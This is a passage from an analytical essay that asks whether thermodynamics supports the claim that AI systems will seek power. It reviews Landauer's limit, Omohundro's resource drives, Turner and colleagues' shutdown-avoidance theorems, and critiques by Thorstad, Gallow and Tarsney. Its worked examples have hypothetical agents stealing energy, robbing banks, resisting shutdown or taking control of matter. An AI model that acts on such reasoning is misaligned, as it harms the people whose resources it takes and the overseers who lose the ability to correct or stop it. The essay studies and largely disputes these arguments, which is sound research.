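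Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, emphasises that Lotka meant available energy, the part that can do work. A warm ocean holds a lot of heat, but an organism can't live on that heat without something colder nearby. Sciubba also found that Lotka's principle matches the principles of maximum or minimum entropy production only under strict additional conditions. Hall and McWhirter, who support the maximum power principle, complain that research on these principles is fragmented and that their advocates often attack strawman versions of one another's ideas.

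Ecologists have reported that Lotka's principle predicts which of two species will win when they compete in a laboratory. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* (2026) goes further and treats energy flow as the direction of evolution in general. Han and colleagues also connect the principle to their experiment with silver particles, and they extrapolate from that experiment to civilisations.

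The web essay *Bright light* objects that organisms don't compete only for energy. A desert plant may have more sunlight than it can use and die for lack of water. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow but helps it get a mate. Replying that each organism still maximises power "under its constraints" risks the same circular reasoning as with entropy production. Lotka's wording avoids some of this trouble because it specifies energy that goes toward the survival of the species. An animal that captured twice as much food but burned off the extra energy by running aimlessly would gain no advantage.

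### When competition rewards energy capture

Suppose two strains of microbe live on sugar. The fast strain doubles every hour but needs two units of sugar to make a new cell. The thrifty strain doubles every two hours and needs only one. We start with one cell of each and 1,000 units of sugar in each flask. The table shows how many cells there are when the sugar runs out.

| Where they grow | Fast strain | Thrifty strain |
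|---|---|---|
| Together in one flask | about 490 | about 22 |
| Each in its own flask | 501 | 1,001 |

In the shared flask, the rival gets any sugar that the thrifty strain saves, but in separate flasks the thrifty strain keeps it. If we then mixed the cells from the separate flasks and started new flasks with random ones, the thrifty strain would start twice as many as its rival. Yeast has a similar tradeoff, since it can ferment sugar quickly, yielding about two molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose, or respire it more slowly, yielding many more.

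Both strains obey the second law in both experiments. We can predict which strain will win from which cells can take the leftover sugar, but not from how much entropy the sugar could produce. Lotka himself argued that natural selection provides information that the first and second laws of thermodynamics can't.

Competition favours greater energy capture when individuals differ in how much they capture and pass the difference on, when energy limits how many offspring they have, and when rivals can take whatever they leave. It can favour using less energy when each individual has its own patch of food, or when long shortages kill those that use food quickly. Seeds and bacterial spores survive shortages by using hardly any energy, and an animal may do better by storing free energy than by burning it. Fast growth with unlimited food isn't enough for selection. *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection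 in molecular replicators* (2021) notes that replicators growing exponentially don't experience selection, so it studies a system in which a steady outflow removes them. The faster type then displaces the slower one because the slower one can't replace its losses.

The accelerationist post also uses this kind of reasoning. It cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when individuals vary more in fitness, and uses it to argue for competitive markets and light regulation. But Fisher's theorem is about inheritance and reproduction and doesn't involve entropy or free energy. It applies to companies only if successful companies pass on their traits in a similar way.

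The argument that AI will displace humans would also be stronger if it relied on selection instead of the second law. Anyone making it would then have to specify which AI systems get copied, who or what copies them, and whether systems that gain more energy get copied more often. If AI systems controlled their own copying and competed for a shared supply of electricity, selection might well favour those that captured the most electricity. But a company that pays for its electricity has a reason to copy the model that uses less of it to do the same work.

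## What resources does physics say any agent must have?

A person writing a novel, a bacterium and a chess program all need free energy, although they have little else in common. The most modest argument from physics that intelligent systems seek power starts with this shared need. It assumes only the accepted laws of thermodynamics and an agent with a goal that takes time to reach. It doesn't require the further assumption that matter tends toward faster dissipation.

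### Acting, repairing and erasing

An agent that lifts a one-kilogram book onto a shelf one metre up does about 10 joules of work. It could in principle recover this energy by lowering the book, but friction turns some of it into heat each time. Repair also takes free energy. Heat and chemical reactions gradually disorder any body or machine, and putting the parts back in order lowers their entropy, so the entropy of something else must rise.

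The same reasoning applies to memory, where it gives an exact minimum. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possibility and therefore no entropy. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses. At temperature T, they do this by absorbing heat of at least

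E = kT ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. It is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at 300 kelvin, and a hundredth of that at 3 kelvin, which is close to the present temperature of empty space.

An agent on a warm planet can't reduce the total energy it needs to erase a bit by refrigerating its memory. Moving one joule of heat from 3 kelvin up to 300 takes at least 99 joules of work, which brings the total back to at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that the most efficient way to cool a computer is to connect it to the coldest surroundings that occur naturally.

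Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. Suppose a computer replaces two bits with a single bit that is 1 if both were 1 and 0 otherwise. If the result is 0, the original two bits can't be recovered from it. The computer can avoid this loss by keeping every intermediate result, copying out the answer, and then running all its steps backwards until it returns to its original state. In principle, this kind of reversible computing requires no minimum energy per step.

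But even a reversible computer needs some free energy. Sandberg and colleagues explain that it must have blank memory for its answers and must correct errors. Heat occasionally knocks a stored bit over the energy barrier that separates 0 from 1. The probability of this shrinks exponentially with the barrier's height, from about one in 22,000 for a barrier of 10kT to one in 2 × 10¹⁷ for 40kT, but never reaches zero. The computer can move an error onto a spare bit, but it must eventually use free energy to erase that bit before reusing it.

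### How far above the limit computers run

Present computers use far more energy than this limit, so it doesn't help estimate how much electricity they need. The most efficient supercomputer in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026), a machine in Toulouse called KAIROS, performed about 73 billion floating-point operations (pieces of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers) per joule. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives separate figures for the energy used to do such arithmetic on a chip and to fetch data from memory outside it. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates the energy a language model uses to produce one token, a piece of text three or four characters long.

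| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's limit for one bit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit floating-point operation on a chip | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 460 million |
| One floating-point operation on KAIROS, counting the whole machine | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.8 billion |
| Fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 450 billion |
| One token from a language model | 1.8 | 6 × 10²⁰ |

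The comparison is slightly unfair, because each of these operations involves more than one bit. Litowitz and colleagues take the minimum for a token to be the energy needed to erase 12 bits, but the energy actually used is still about 5 × 10¹⁹ times higher. Producing a token takes around 10¹² floating-point operations, each of which switches many logic gates, and a gate dissipates between a thousand and a million times the limit each time it switches.

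Ordinary electronics may never reach the limit. According to *Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations* (2025), physicists have tested the limit with increasing precision by slowly erasing bits stored in microscopic particles held in place by light. But *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports that a standard type of computer memory stayed above the limit even when erasure was effectively infinitely slow, because the cells were already out of equilibrium when each erasure began.

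### From a need to a drive

Omohundro argues that more space, time, free energy and matter would help with almost any goal, and physics sets limits involving all four. Landauer's limit concerns free energy. Litowitz and colleagues cite a calculation that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume can store at most about 10³¹ bits and perform at most about 10⁵¹ operations per second. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) adds that quantum mechanics limits how quickly a basic logical operation can happen. A large enough task will therefore require more matter, space or time.

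These limits show that every goal requires some resources, but whether an agent wants more than the minimum depends on the goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would help it, as would money for books and tutors, so Omohundro expects it to break into computers and rob banks. It would also hurry, because resources acquired early are useful for longer and are no longer available to rivals. Much of this behavior depends on the robot wanting to win as many games as possible. A robot that wanted to win only one game would have little use for resources after that game.

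Two hypothetical agents, both running on hardware as efficient as KAIROS, illustrate the difference. The task agent's goal is to complete one calculation of 10¹⁵ operations. Each attempt uses about 14 kilojoules, roughly what a 10-watt lamp uses in 23 minutes, and has a 90% chance of success. The other agent's goal is to perform as many operations as possible. Either agent can try to steal energy from a neighbour, with a 99% chance of doubling its supply and a 1% chance of being shut down before it can work on its goal.

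| Energy it already has | Task agent's chance of success without stealing | With stealing | Other agent's expected operations without stealing | With stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for 1 attempt | 90% | 98.0% | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ |
| Enough for 2 attempts | 99% | 98.99% | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3.96 × 10¹⁵ |
| Enough for 3 attempts | 99.9% | 99.0% | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 5.94 × 10¹⁵ |

The task agent steals only if it has enough energy for just one attempt. If it has enough for two or more, the risk of being shut down outweighs the benefit of another attempt. The other agent gains from stealing no matter how much energy it has, and would gain from stealing again afterwards.

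A limited goal doesn't guarantee restraint, however. The task agent steals when it is short of energy. If theft had no risk or other downside, the agent would gain a little from every extra attempt it could make, so it would have no reason to stop. A goal that needs little power at any moment can also need an unlimited total amount of energy. Keeping a 10-watt lamp lit takes about 315 megajoules a year, and an agent that wanted to keep it lit forever would have good reason to secure enough energy for a very long time.

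The physical limits also don't determine how an agent gets its resources. Omohundro lists trade alongside manipulation, theft and murder. A joule does the same work whether the agent bought it or stole it, so the choice depends on what else the agent values and on how others would respond. We can't learn from physics how many of the goals an AI system might have are unlimited, either.

### Burning energy or storing it

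If the maximum entropy production principle were true without restriction, a system with a charged battery and a wire should drain the battery as fast as it can. An agent that values the battery as a means to something else should save the charge until it needs it. These predictions conflict, so an argument that AI will seek power can't rely on both.

Omohundro's account favors storing energy. Besides a drive to acquire resources, it includes a drive to use them efficiently, so that "every joule of energy" counts toward the goal. In an earlier paper on self-improving systems, Omohundro (2007) wrote that this drive leads to reversible computation and to adiabatic physical action, which means making changes gently enough to waste almost no energy as heat. An agent that did this perfectly would produce hardly any entropy per action.

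An agent that saves a battery's charge today may well use it to build solar panels, and then dissipate far more energy over the next century than it could by draining the battery now. A defender of the entropy principle might therefore say that saving only delays dissipation. But high energy consumption is evidence for the principle only if the agent also prefers waste when it has a choice. If the agent could do the same job in two ways, one of which turned half as much free energy into heat, it would choose the less wasteful way and have more left for other jobs, whereas the principle predicts that it would choose the more wasteful one.

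### Waiting for a colder universe

In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether intelligent life could think forever on a finite supply of energy. His plan relied on the expansion of the universe, which keeps cooling empty space. Suppose a civilisation uses half its remaining energy, hibernates until its surroundings have fallen to half their temperature, and then repeats the cycle. It uses 1/2 of its original supply in the first active period, 1/4 in the next, then 1/8, and never runs out. Erasing a bit takes half as much energy at half the temperature, so every active period allows the same number of erasures. The total number of thoughts has no limit, although the waits between active periods keep getting longer.

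Dyson's plan fails if the temperature stops falling. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and such a universe contains faint radiation that never fades. Sandberg and colleagues put its temperature at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which the background of space will reach in about 1.4 trillion years. Erasing a bit will then take at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so a finite supply of energy will allow only a finite number of erasures, though about 10³⁰ times as many as the same energy would allow today.

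Sandberg and colleagues used this figure to explain why we see no aliens. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season, is that older civilisations have already spread through large regions of space, gathered resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder. Like Omohundro's argument, the hypothesis depends on the premise that more resources help with nearly any goal. It also requires that these civilisations can defend their resources and keep their own members from using them early.

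The wait would have to be extremely safe, because a 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years averages only about one part in 20 billion per year. A civilisation with a greater chance than that of losing its store each year would do better, on average, to use it sooner. Sandberg and colleagues argue that mature civilisations would face little risk and could pause their minds, so that the wait would seem to take no time.

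### Why waiting may not help

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that the thermodynamics behind the hypothesis is wrong for the universe as it is now. Landauer's limit depends on temperature because it assumes that the entropy from an erased bit goes into surroundings at temperature T. A civilisation could put that entropy somewhere else. The resource that erasure uses up is negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory at any temperature.

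For example, suppose two blocks of metal are at 400 and 300 kelvin, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. If they touch, both end up at 350 kelvin and their total entropy rises by about 20.6 joules per kelvin. If an ideal engine runs on the temperature difference instead, it can use that same increase in entropy to erase about 2 × 10²⁴ bits. This number is the same whether space is at 3 kelvin or 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the entropy stays in the blocks.

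Waiting does let a civilisation erase more bits once everything it controls has reached the same temperature, because it can then get work only from the temperature difference between its matter and the sky. Suppose its matter is at 3 kelvin and space cools from 3 kelvin to 0.03. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, waiting until the end allows about seven times as many erasures as using the difference in two stages, when space reaches 0.3 kelvin and again at 0.03. Using the difference continuously as it appears allows almost none.

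But even then, according to Bennett and colleagues, the civilisation could avoid waiting by building an insulated container around some of the background radiation and putting its entropy there, where the entropy would still be accessible later. It could repeat this as long as it had matter for more containers. They conclude that a civilisation has no reason to wait while there is still matter within reach that it hasn't taken control of and fully exploited. The cooling of space is therefore an extra reason to take control of matter, even matter that is cold and inert.

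The objection is convincing for the present universe, where hot stars shine into cold space and waste huge amounts of negentropy. Anders Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the original argument fairly. Bennett and colleagues admit that their conclusion about the far future is less secure, because their model leaves out much of what an expanding universe does to radiation. In both papers, a civilisation with unlimited goals should acquire resources early, but the papers differ on when it should use them. Neither recommends burning free energy for its own sake, and Bennett and colleagues regard an ordinary star as wasting resources that such a civilisation could use.

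A civilisation that conserved resources would therefore look very different from one that produced entropy as fast as possible. The fast producer should glow with waste heat, whereas Sandberg and colleagues predict that aestivators would suppress natural processes that use up resources they want later. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a further possibility, in which a civilisation does most of its computing in efficient local centres and sends probes and archives to nearby stars, spreading widely without using much energy.

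### Intelligence as work per unit of information

Thrift also appears in a recent attempt to define intelligence physically. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes the measure

χ = W / I

where W is the work an agent causes in its environment and I is the amount of information it irreversibly processes, for instance by erasing it. I is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. Because χ is a ratio, size alone doesn't raise it. Ten identical machines that do ten times the work and erase ten times as much information have the same χ as one. An agent would therefore not improve its score simply by acquiring more hardware of the same kind.

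Fagan's definition of W complicates this. It counts the free energy the agent causes to dissipate in the environment, compared with what would have dissipated if the agent had stayed passive. The table applies this definition to four simple cases, in each of which the agent irreversibly processes 1,000 nats. It ignores the energy needed to move a switch.

| What the agent does | W (joules) | χ (joules per nat) |
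|---|---|---|
| Takes in 100 joules of free energy and stores it without loss | 0 | 0 |
| Takes in 100 joules and spends it on a job outside, where it all ends up as heat | 100 | 0.1 |
| Opens a dam, releasing a billion joules | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| Closes a dam that would have lost a billion joules | −10⁹ | −10⁶ |

In this form, χ is high when an agent processes little information and releases a lot of energy in the world. Acquiring energy doesn't raise χ until the agent spends it, and saving energy that would have been wasted lowers χ. An engineer who found a way to do the job in the second row with 50 joules would halve their score. χ therefore doesn't measure efficient use of resources in Omohundro's sense. Control over large stores of energy would help an agent raise χ, since opening a large dam takes no more thought than opening a small one.

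Fagan offers a second version that counts only the part of W aligned with a specified goal. This is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, because flooding a valley by accident would no longer earn a high score. But whether acquiring resources raises the score then depends on the goal, as it did for the chess robot. Both versions only define intelligence, so an agent can have a high χ without trying to raise it.

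Greater efficiency also doesn't necessarily lead an agent or a society to use less energy. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making it worthwhile in more industries. Litowitz and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. Between November 2021 and late 2024, the price of a fixed level of language-model performance fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens, and they argue that cheaper tokens raise total energy use by making more applications worthwhile. The demand comes from people who find new uses for the tokens, so it again depends on what someone wants.

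Fagan also outlines an approach to AI safety based on strictly limiting irreversible information processing and entropy production. A cap on processing alone would not limit what an agent could do because, as Fagan notes, flipping a single bit can set off a large automated action.

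## Do counting arguments for power-seeking work like statistical mechanics?

Statistical mechanics uses counts of arrangements to explain why tossed coins end up as a mix of heads and tails. A similar argument about AI uses counts of possible goals. If keeping options open serves more of these goals than giving them up does, an agent whose goal we don't know will probably keep its options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a precise version of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

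### Two doors

Their theorem is about Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe an agent's choices. Each process has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average.

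Suppose an agent faces a red door and a blue door. The red door opens onto a corridor that leads only to room A. The blue door opens onto a similar corridor that leads to rooms B and C. The agent stays forever in the room it enters, and only the rooms give rewards, so its best policy is to go to the room with the highest reward.

| Highest reward | Middle | Lowest | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | Red |
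| A | C | B | Red |
| B | A | C | Blue |
| B | C | A | Blue |
| C | A | B | Blue |
| C | B | A | Blue |

Four of the six orderings favour the blue door. If we draw the three rewards independently from the same distribution, with no ties, the orderings are equally likely, so the blue door is best two times in three. If it led to 99 rooms and the other door still led to one, it would be best 99 times in 100.

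The theorem doesn't require independent draws. We can start with any probabilities over reward functions and swap the rewards among the states in different ways. If the region behind one door contains a copy of the region behind the other, at least as many of the swapped versions favour the door to the larger region as favour the other door. In this example, room B and its corridor are a copy of room A and its corridor, and room C is extra.

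Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. In many models, shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can still reach many others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying on. This tendency depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0, only the next state matters, and if every state's reward comes from the same distribution, each possible next state is equally likely to be the best.

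They also define power as an average over goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in that state. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the red corridor has a power of 1/2, the average of one reward, and the blue corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. Unlike empowerment, this measure depends on how much the reachable outcomes are worth to agents with different goals.

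Most goals sometimes favour the option with less power. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals. Similarly, suppose an airport serves three towns, and a railway station serves two of them faster. The airport offers more destinations, but it is the better choice only for people going to the third town.

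### Why physicists can count states equally

The rooms resemble microstates and the doors resemble macrostates. The blue door leads to two rooms, so it would have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, while the red door leads to only one and would have an entropy of zero. Turner and colleagues call independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 "the maximum-entropy distribution". This is Jaynes's rule applied to goals, and it can mislead us if we have missed something, as it can with the die.

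Physicists have two reasons to weight arrangements equally, besides not knowing which are more likely. The first comes from how systems change over time. If we keep picking coins at random and tossing them again, each arrangement is as likely to change into another as the other is to change back, so in the long run all 16 arrangements are equally common. The second is that predictions based on equal weighting match experiments, such as the prediction that warming four grams of helium in a sealed container by one kelvin takes about 12.5 joules.

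Physicists also know when the weights should be unequal. If a system exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T, a state with energy E has a weight proportional to e^(−E/kT). Suppose a particle has one low-energy state and two states that are 2.9kT higher. It will spend about 90% of its time in the low-energy state, although the higher states outnumber it. We can predict this by measuring the energies.

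### Where could the weights for goals come from?

If an AI system has goals in the relevant sense, they come from its training. Suppose training makes room A the most rewarding room 90% of the time, and rooms B and C 5% of the time each. The red door is now best 90% of the time, just as the particle spends 90% of its time in the low state. Adding a million rooms behind the blue door wouldn't change this if training still made room A the most rewarding 90% of the time.

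The theorem remains true in this case, because it also covers the versions in which we swap the rooms' chances.

| Chance that A is best | Chance that B is best | Chance that C is best | Door more likely to be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | Red |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | Blue |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | Blue |

Two of the three versions favour the blue door, but only the top row describes the agent we trained. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that what optimal policies tend to look like seems to depend on our prior beliefs about the reward. They also leave it to future work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn.

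The philosopher David Thorstad calls this problem "motivational inertness", meaning that we can't directly infer how an agent with its actual goals will behave from facts about rearranged goals. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. If we swap the values this person places on the two outcomes, robbery ranks highest. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, a crime ranks highest in three-quarters of the orderings instead of half. But listing more crimes doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

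In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes a related objection. We want to know what AI systems will do given their designers' choices, and a theorem that leaves out those choices can show at most that designers should use some judgment.

A defender of the counting argument could answer that designers have limited control over what a system learns. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Both goals had led to good performance in training, so the reward didn't distinguish between them. Perhaps we should then count all the goals that fit the training and weight those equally.

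This is a better argument than counting every conceivable goal, but the equal weights still need support. A network may learn some of the goals that fit its training far more easily than others. The example with keys suggests that training could make resource-seeking more likely than equal weights imply, since keys are a resource that helped in training. To find the weights, researchers would need to train many systems and observe which goals they learn, much as physicists measure energies.

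Thorstad expects mistakes like the one with the keys to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of data. To support this, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a system would act when pursuing a goal with real tools, but it suggests that training didn't set the model's values at random.

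*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes the designers' influence differently, by measuring how many bits of information about the true goal the agent's reward contains. One bit can distinguish two equally likely goals, and 20 bits can distinguish about a million. Unless the number of bits is astronomically large, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises this reward will cause a catastrophe. If we limit the agent's capabilities enough, even a modest number of bits can make it useful. This result concerns agents that maximise an imperfect reward without restraint. Whether training produces such agents is again a separate question.

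### How many rooms are there?

Even if we weight all final states equally, we still have to decide what counts as a final state. Suppose room A has ten chairs, and we count sitting in each one as a separate final state with its own independent reward. There are now twelve final states, ten of them behind the red door, so the red door is best five times in six. Only our description of the building has changed. In physics, quantum mechanics determines how many states a system has, and a wrong count leads to wrong predictions about measurable things such as heat.

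Thorstad uses a similar example, called Dreamland, against the shutdown argument. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

If this prediction is good, we could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. If it isn't, that is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep state and another. But then we can't treat every state's reward as freely exchangeable, and the original argument for avoiding shutdown did that too.

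The outside world does seem more varied than a room full of imaginary sheep, and many goals seem to concern differences among its states. A defender of counting arguments could point this out, but the defense relies on a judgment about which differences agents are likely to care about, and we can't get that judgment by counting states.

### What would random goals lead to?

Suppose we grant that goals are random. Two philosophers have worked out what would follow, and they reach somewhat different conclusions.

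In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires sampled at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets an independent value, and high and low values are equally likely. In any single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one of them is acquiring resources.

With three or more acts, Sia becomes more likely to choose some than others. Suppose two acts each have a certain outcome, and a third has an equal chance of leading to either of two other outcomes. If the values of outcomes follow a bell curve, Sia picks each certain act about 35% of the time and the gamble about 30%. The gamble's value is an average of two outcomes' values, so it is less often extremely high or low. Gallow calls this a bias toward leaving less to chance.

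Gallow finds two more biases, toward preserving one's desires and toward acts that allow more choices later. The last of these resembles the result with the two doors. But Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement. If anything, an agent that improves its own mind leaves more to chance, because it can't yet know what its improved self will choose. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, also disputes the bias toward preserving desires. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.)

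Much of the disagreement with Turner and colleagues comes from how outcomes are defined. In Gallow's model, an outcome includes the act that led to it. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn humanity into computers, even if the computers would help later. An agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and develop advanced technology. These examples depend on the time and side effects of getting power, which the two-door example leaves out.

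*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original thesis. Tarsney describes a situation by the lotteries it offers, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that a second does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first lets the agent improve on every lottery in the second, whatever the agent wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Having more money or computing power might make such improvements possible, at least approximately.

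But most real choices involve tradeoffs. The following example, adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, has four possible outcomes. With a veto, an agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With a boost, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the best average value each agent can get.

| What the agent wants | With the veto | With the boost |
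|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome (worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one good outcome (worth 1, the others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Whether most agents choose the veto or the boost depends on which kind of goal is more common, even if every outcome is equally likely to be the special one. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict such choices without more information about goals.

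The prediction gets stronger when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0 and the agent's present prospects are worth v. The agent gains from trying if the chance of failure is less than 1 − v. It would accept a risk of almost 50% if v is 0.5, but less than 5% if v is 0.95. Agents that are already doing well, or that face strong rivals, may therefore have little reason to try.

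Tarsney also notes that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If everyone in a group would accept any pizza topping that anyone suggested, each of them would have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. As Thorstad points out, the argument for catastrophe also requires agents to seek so much power that humanity permanently loses its own, and a tendency to keep options open is much weaker than that.

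Gallow and Tarsney agree more than their titles suggest. Tarsney's clearest results are about cases in which an agent can gain power without giving anything up, and Gallow accepts that power would be useful in those cases. The main uncertainty is what agents would give up for power, which depends on their goals and circumstances. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and Gallow assumes this only for the sake of argument, noting that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task.

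### Borrowing the word "entropy"

An informal version of the counting argument borrows more loosely from physics. It holds that dangerous states of the world far outnumber safe ones, so powerful agents will tend to end up in a dangerous one, much as a gas spreads through a room. But a purposeful agent doesn't choose states at random, which is why mechanics can usually put a car back together even though most arrangements of its parts are useless.

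Counting the possible arrangements of the world's atoms doesn't favour takeover either. Most of them contain no people, but they also contain no working computers or power stations. An agent that took control of the world would have to build and maintain very unusual arrangements. A tendency toward the most common arrangements would make it more likely that the world ended up in ruins and the agent was destroyed too.

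In *The Second Law of Intelligence*, Fadli (2025) writes the analogy as equations. Fadli claims that an AI system drifts away from its intended goals unless it is continuously corrected, and that a quantity called ethical entropy rises as it drifts. Ethical entropy is again −Σ p ln p, where p is now the weight the system gives to each goal. With one intended goal and one wrong goal, the formula gives the following values.

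| Weight on intended goal | Weight on wrong goal | Ethical entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 |

A system that pursues only the wrong goal has the same ethical entropy as a perfectly aligned one. Fadli recognises that zero ethical entropy means alignment only if the goal is the intended one. But this undermines the proposed law, because a system that went from an even split between goals to pursuing only the wrong one would become more dangerous while its ethical entropy fell.

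Fadli argues for the drift by counting the possible settings of a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Only a tiny fraction of these settings would make the network perfectly aligned, so random noise in training should carry it toward the rest. Yet only a tiny fraction of settings make a network write fluent English, and training reliably finds those. Fadli could reply that the drift happens when no training signal opposes it. But noise that no training signal opposes would also damage the skills a network needs to pursue power.

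Noise also cannot always raise ethical entropy, although Fadli's argument requires it to. If a system weights its goals equally, its ethical entropy is already at the maximum, and any random change to the weights lowers it.

Fadli's simulations solved an equation from the theory itself, in which ethical entropy rises unless correction opposes it. Ethical entropy rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 without correction and fell to zero with enough correction. Fadli reports that these simulations, of a model with seven billion parameters, confirmed the theory. But they didn't involve training a model, so they show what the equation implies, not whether real systems behave this way.

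A follow-up, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025), did examine the outputs of language models. Fadli trained a classifier to sort responses into five types of behaviour and calculated the entropy of the mix. The entropy averaged 0.70 for versions with little alignment training and 0.12 for versions with more. This plausibly suggests that alignment training makes behaviour more uniform, but low entropy doesn't show that the behaviour is safe, because a model that always gave the same type of harmful response would score zero.

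The evidence for steady drift is weaker still. Fadli reports that entropy in the less aligned models rose by about 0.013 per step in simulated conversations of more than 1,000 steps. At that rate, a model would reach the highest possible entropy for five types of behaviour (ln 5, or 1.61) within 124 steps. In one of the paper's case studies, entropy rose by only 0.36 over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 per interaction.

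*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) uses the same analogy more carefully. It presents its principle as a guide for engineers and explicitly not as a physical law, because outside controls can suppress the tendency it describes. Fadli's framework would be easier to defend if it were presented the same way, but it would still need a measure that distinguishes good goals from bad ones.

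Fadli's theory takes the tendency to seek power from earlier work on AI, so even a successful proof would not explain where that tendency comes from. In the theory, instrumental convergence only amplifies drift, because an agent that has begun to seek power may resist correction. The paper leaves the effect of power-seeking on the equations for future research.

### Does instrumental convergence need a law of physics?

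Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't involve energy, heat or temperature. The blue door would still be best for four of the six orderings if the two doors were in a video game with no second law of thermodynamics. Gallow and Tarsney also use only probabilities, preferences and choices.

Physics helps determine which things are useful, such as free energy. If a machine produced unlimited free energy, agents would have less reason to compete for fuel, but they might still compete for space or time. An agent behind a locked door would also still have fewer options than one outside.

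Instrumental convergence could therefore still be true if causal entropic forces don't exist or if the maximum entropy production principle is false. Its main difficulties concern which goals AI systems will have and what they would risk for power. Proving the maximum entropy production principle wouldn't resolve these, because the heat a computer gives off during training doesn't determine what the network learns. Two training runs on the same machine could use the same amount of electricity even if one rewarded the agent for accepting shutdown and the other for resisting it.
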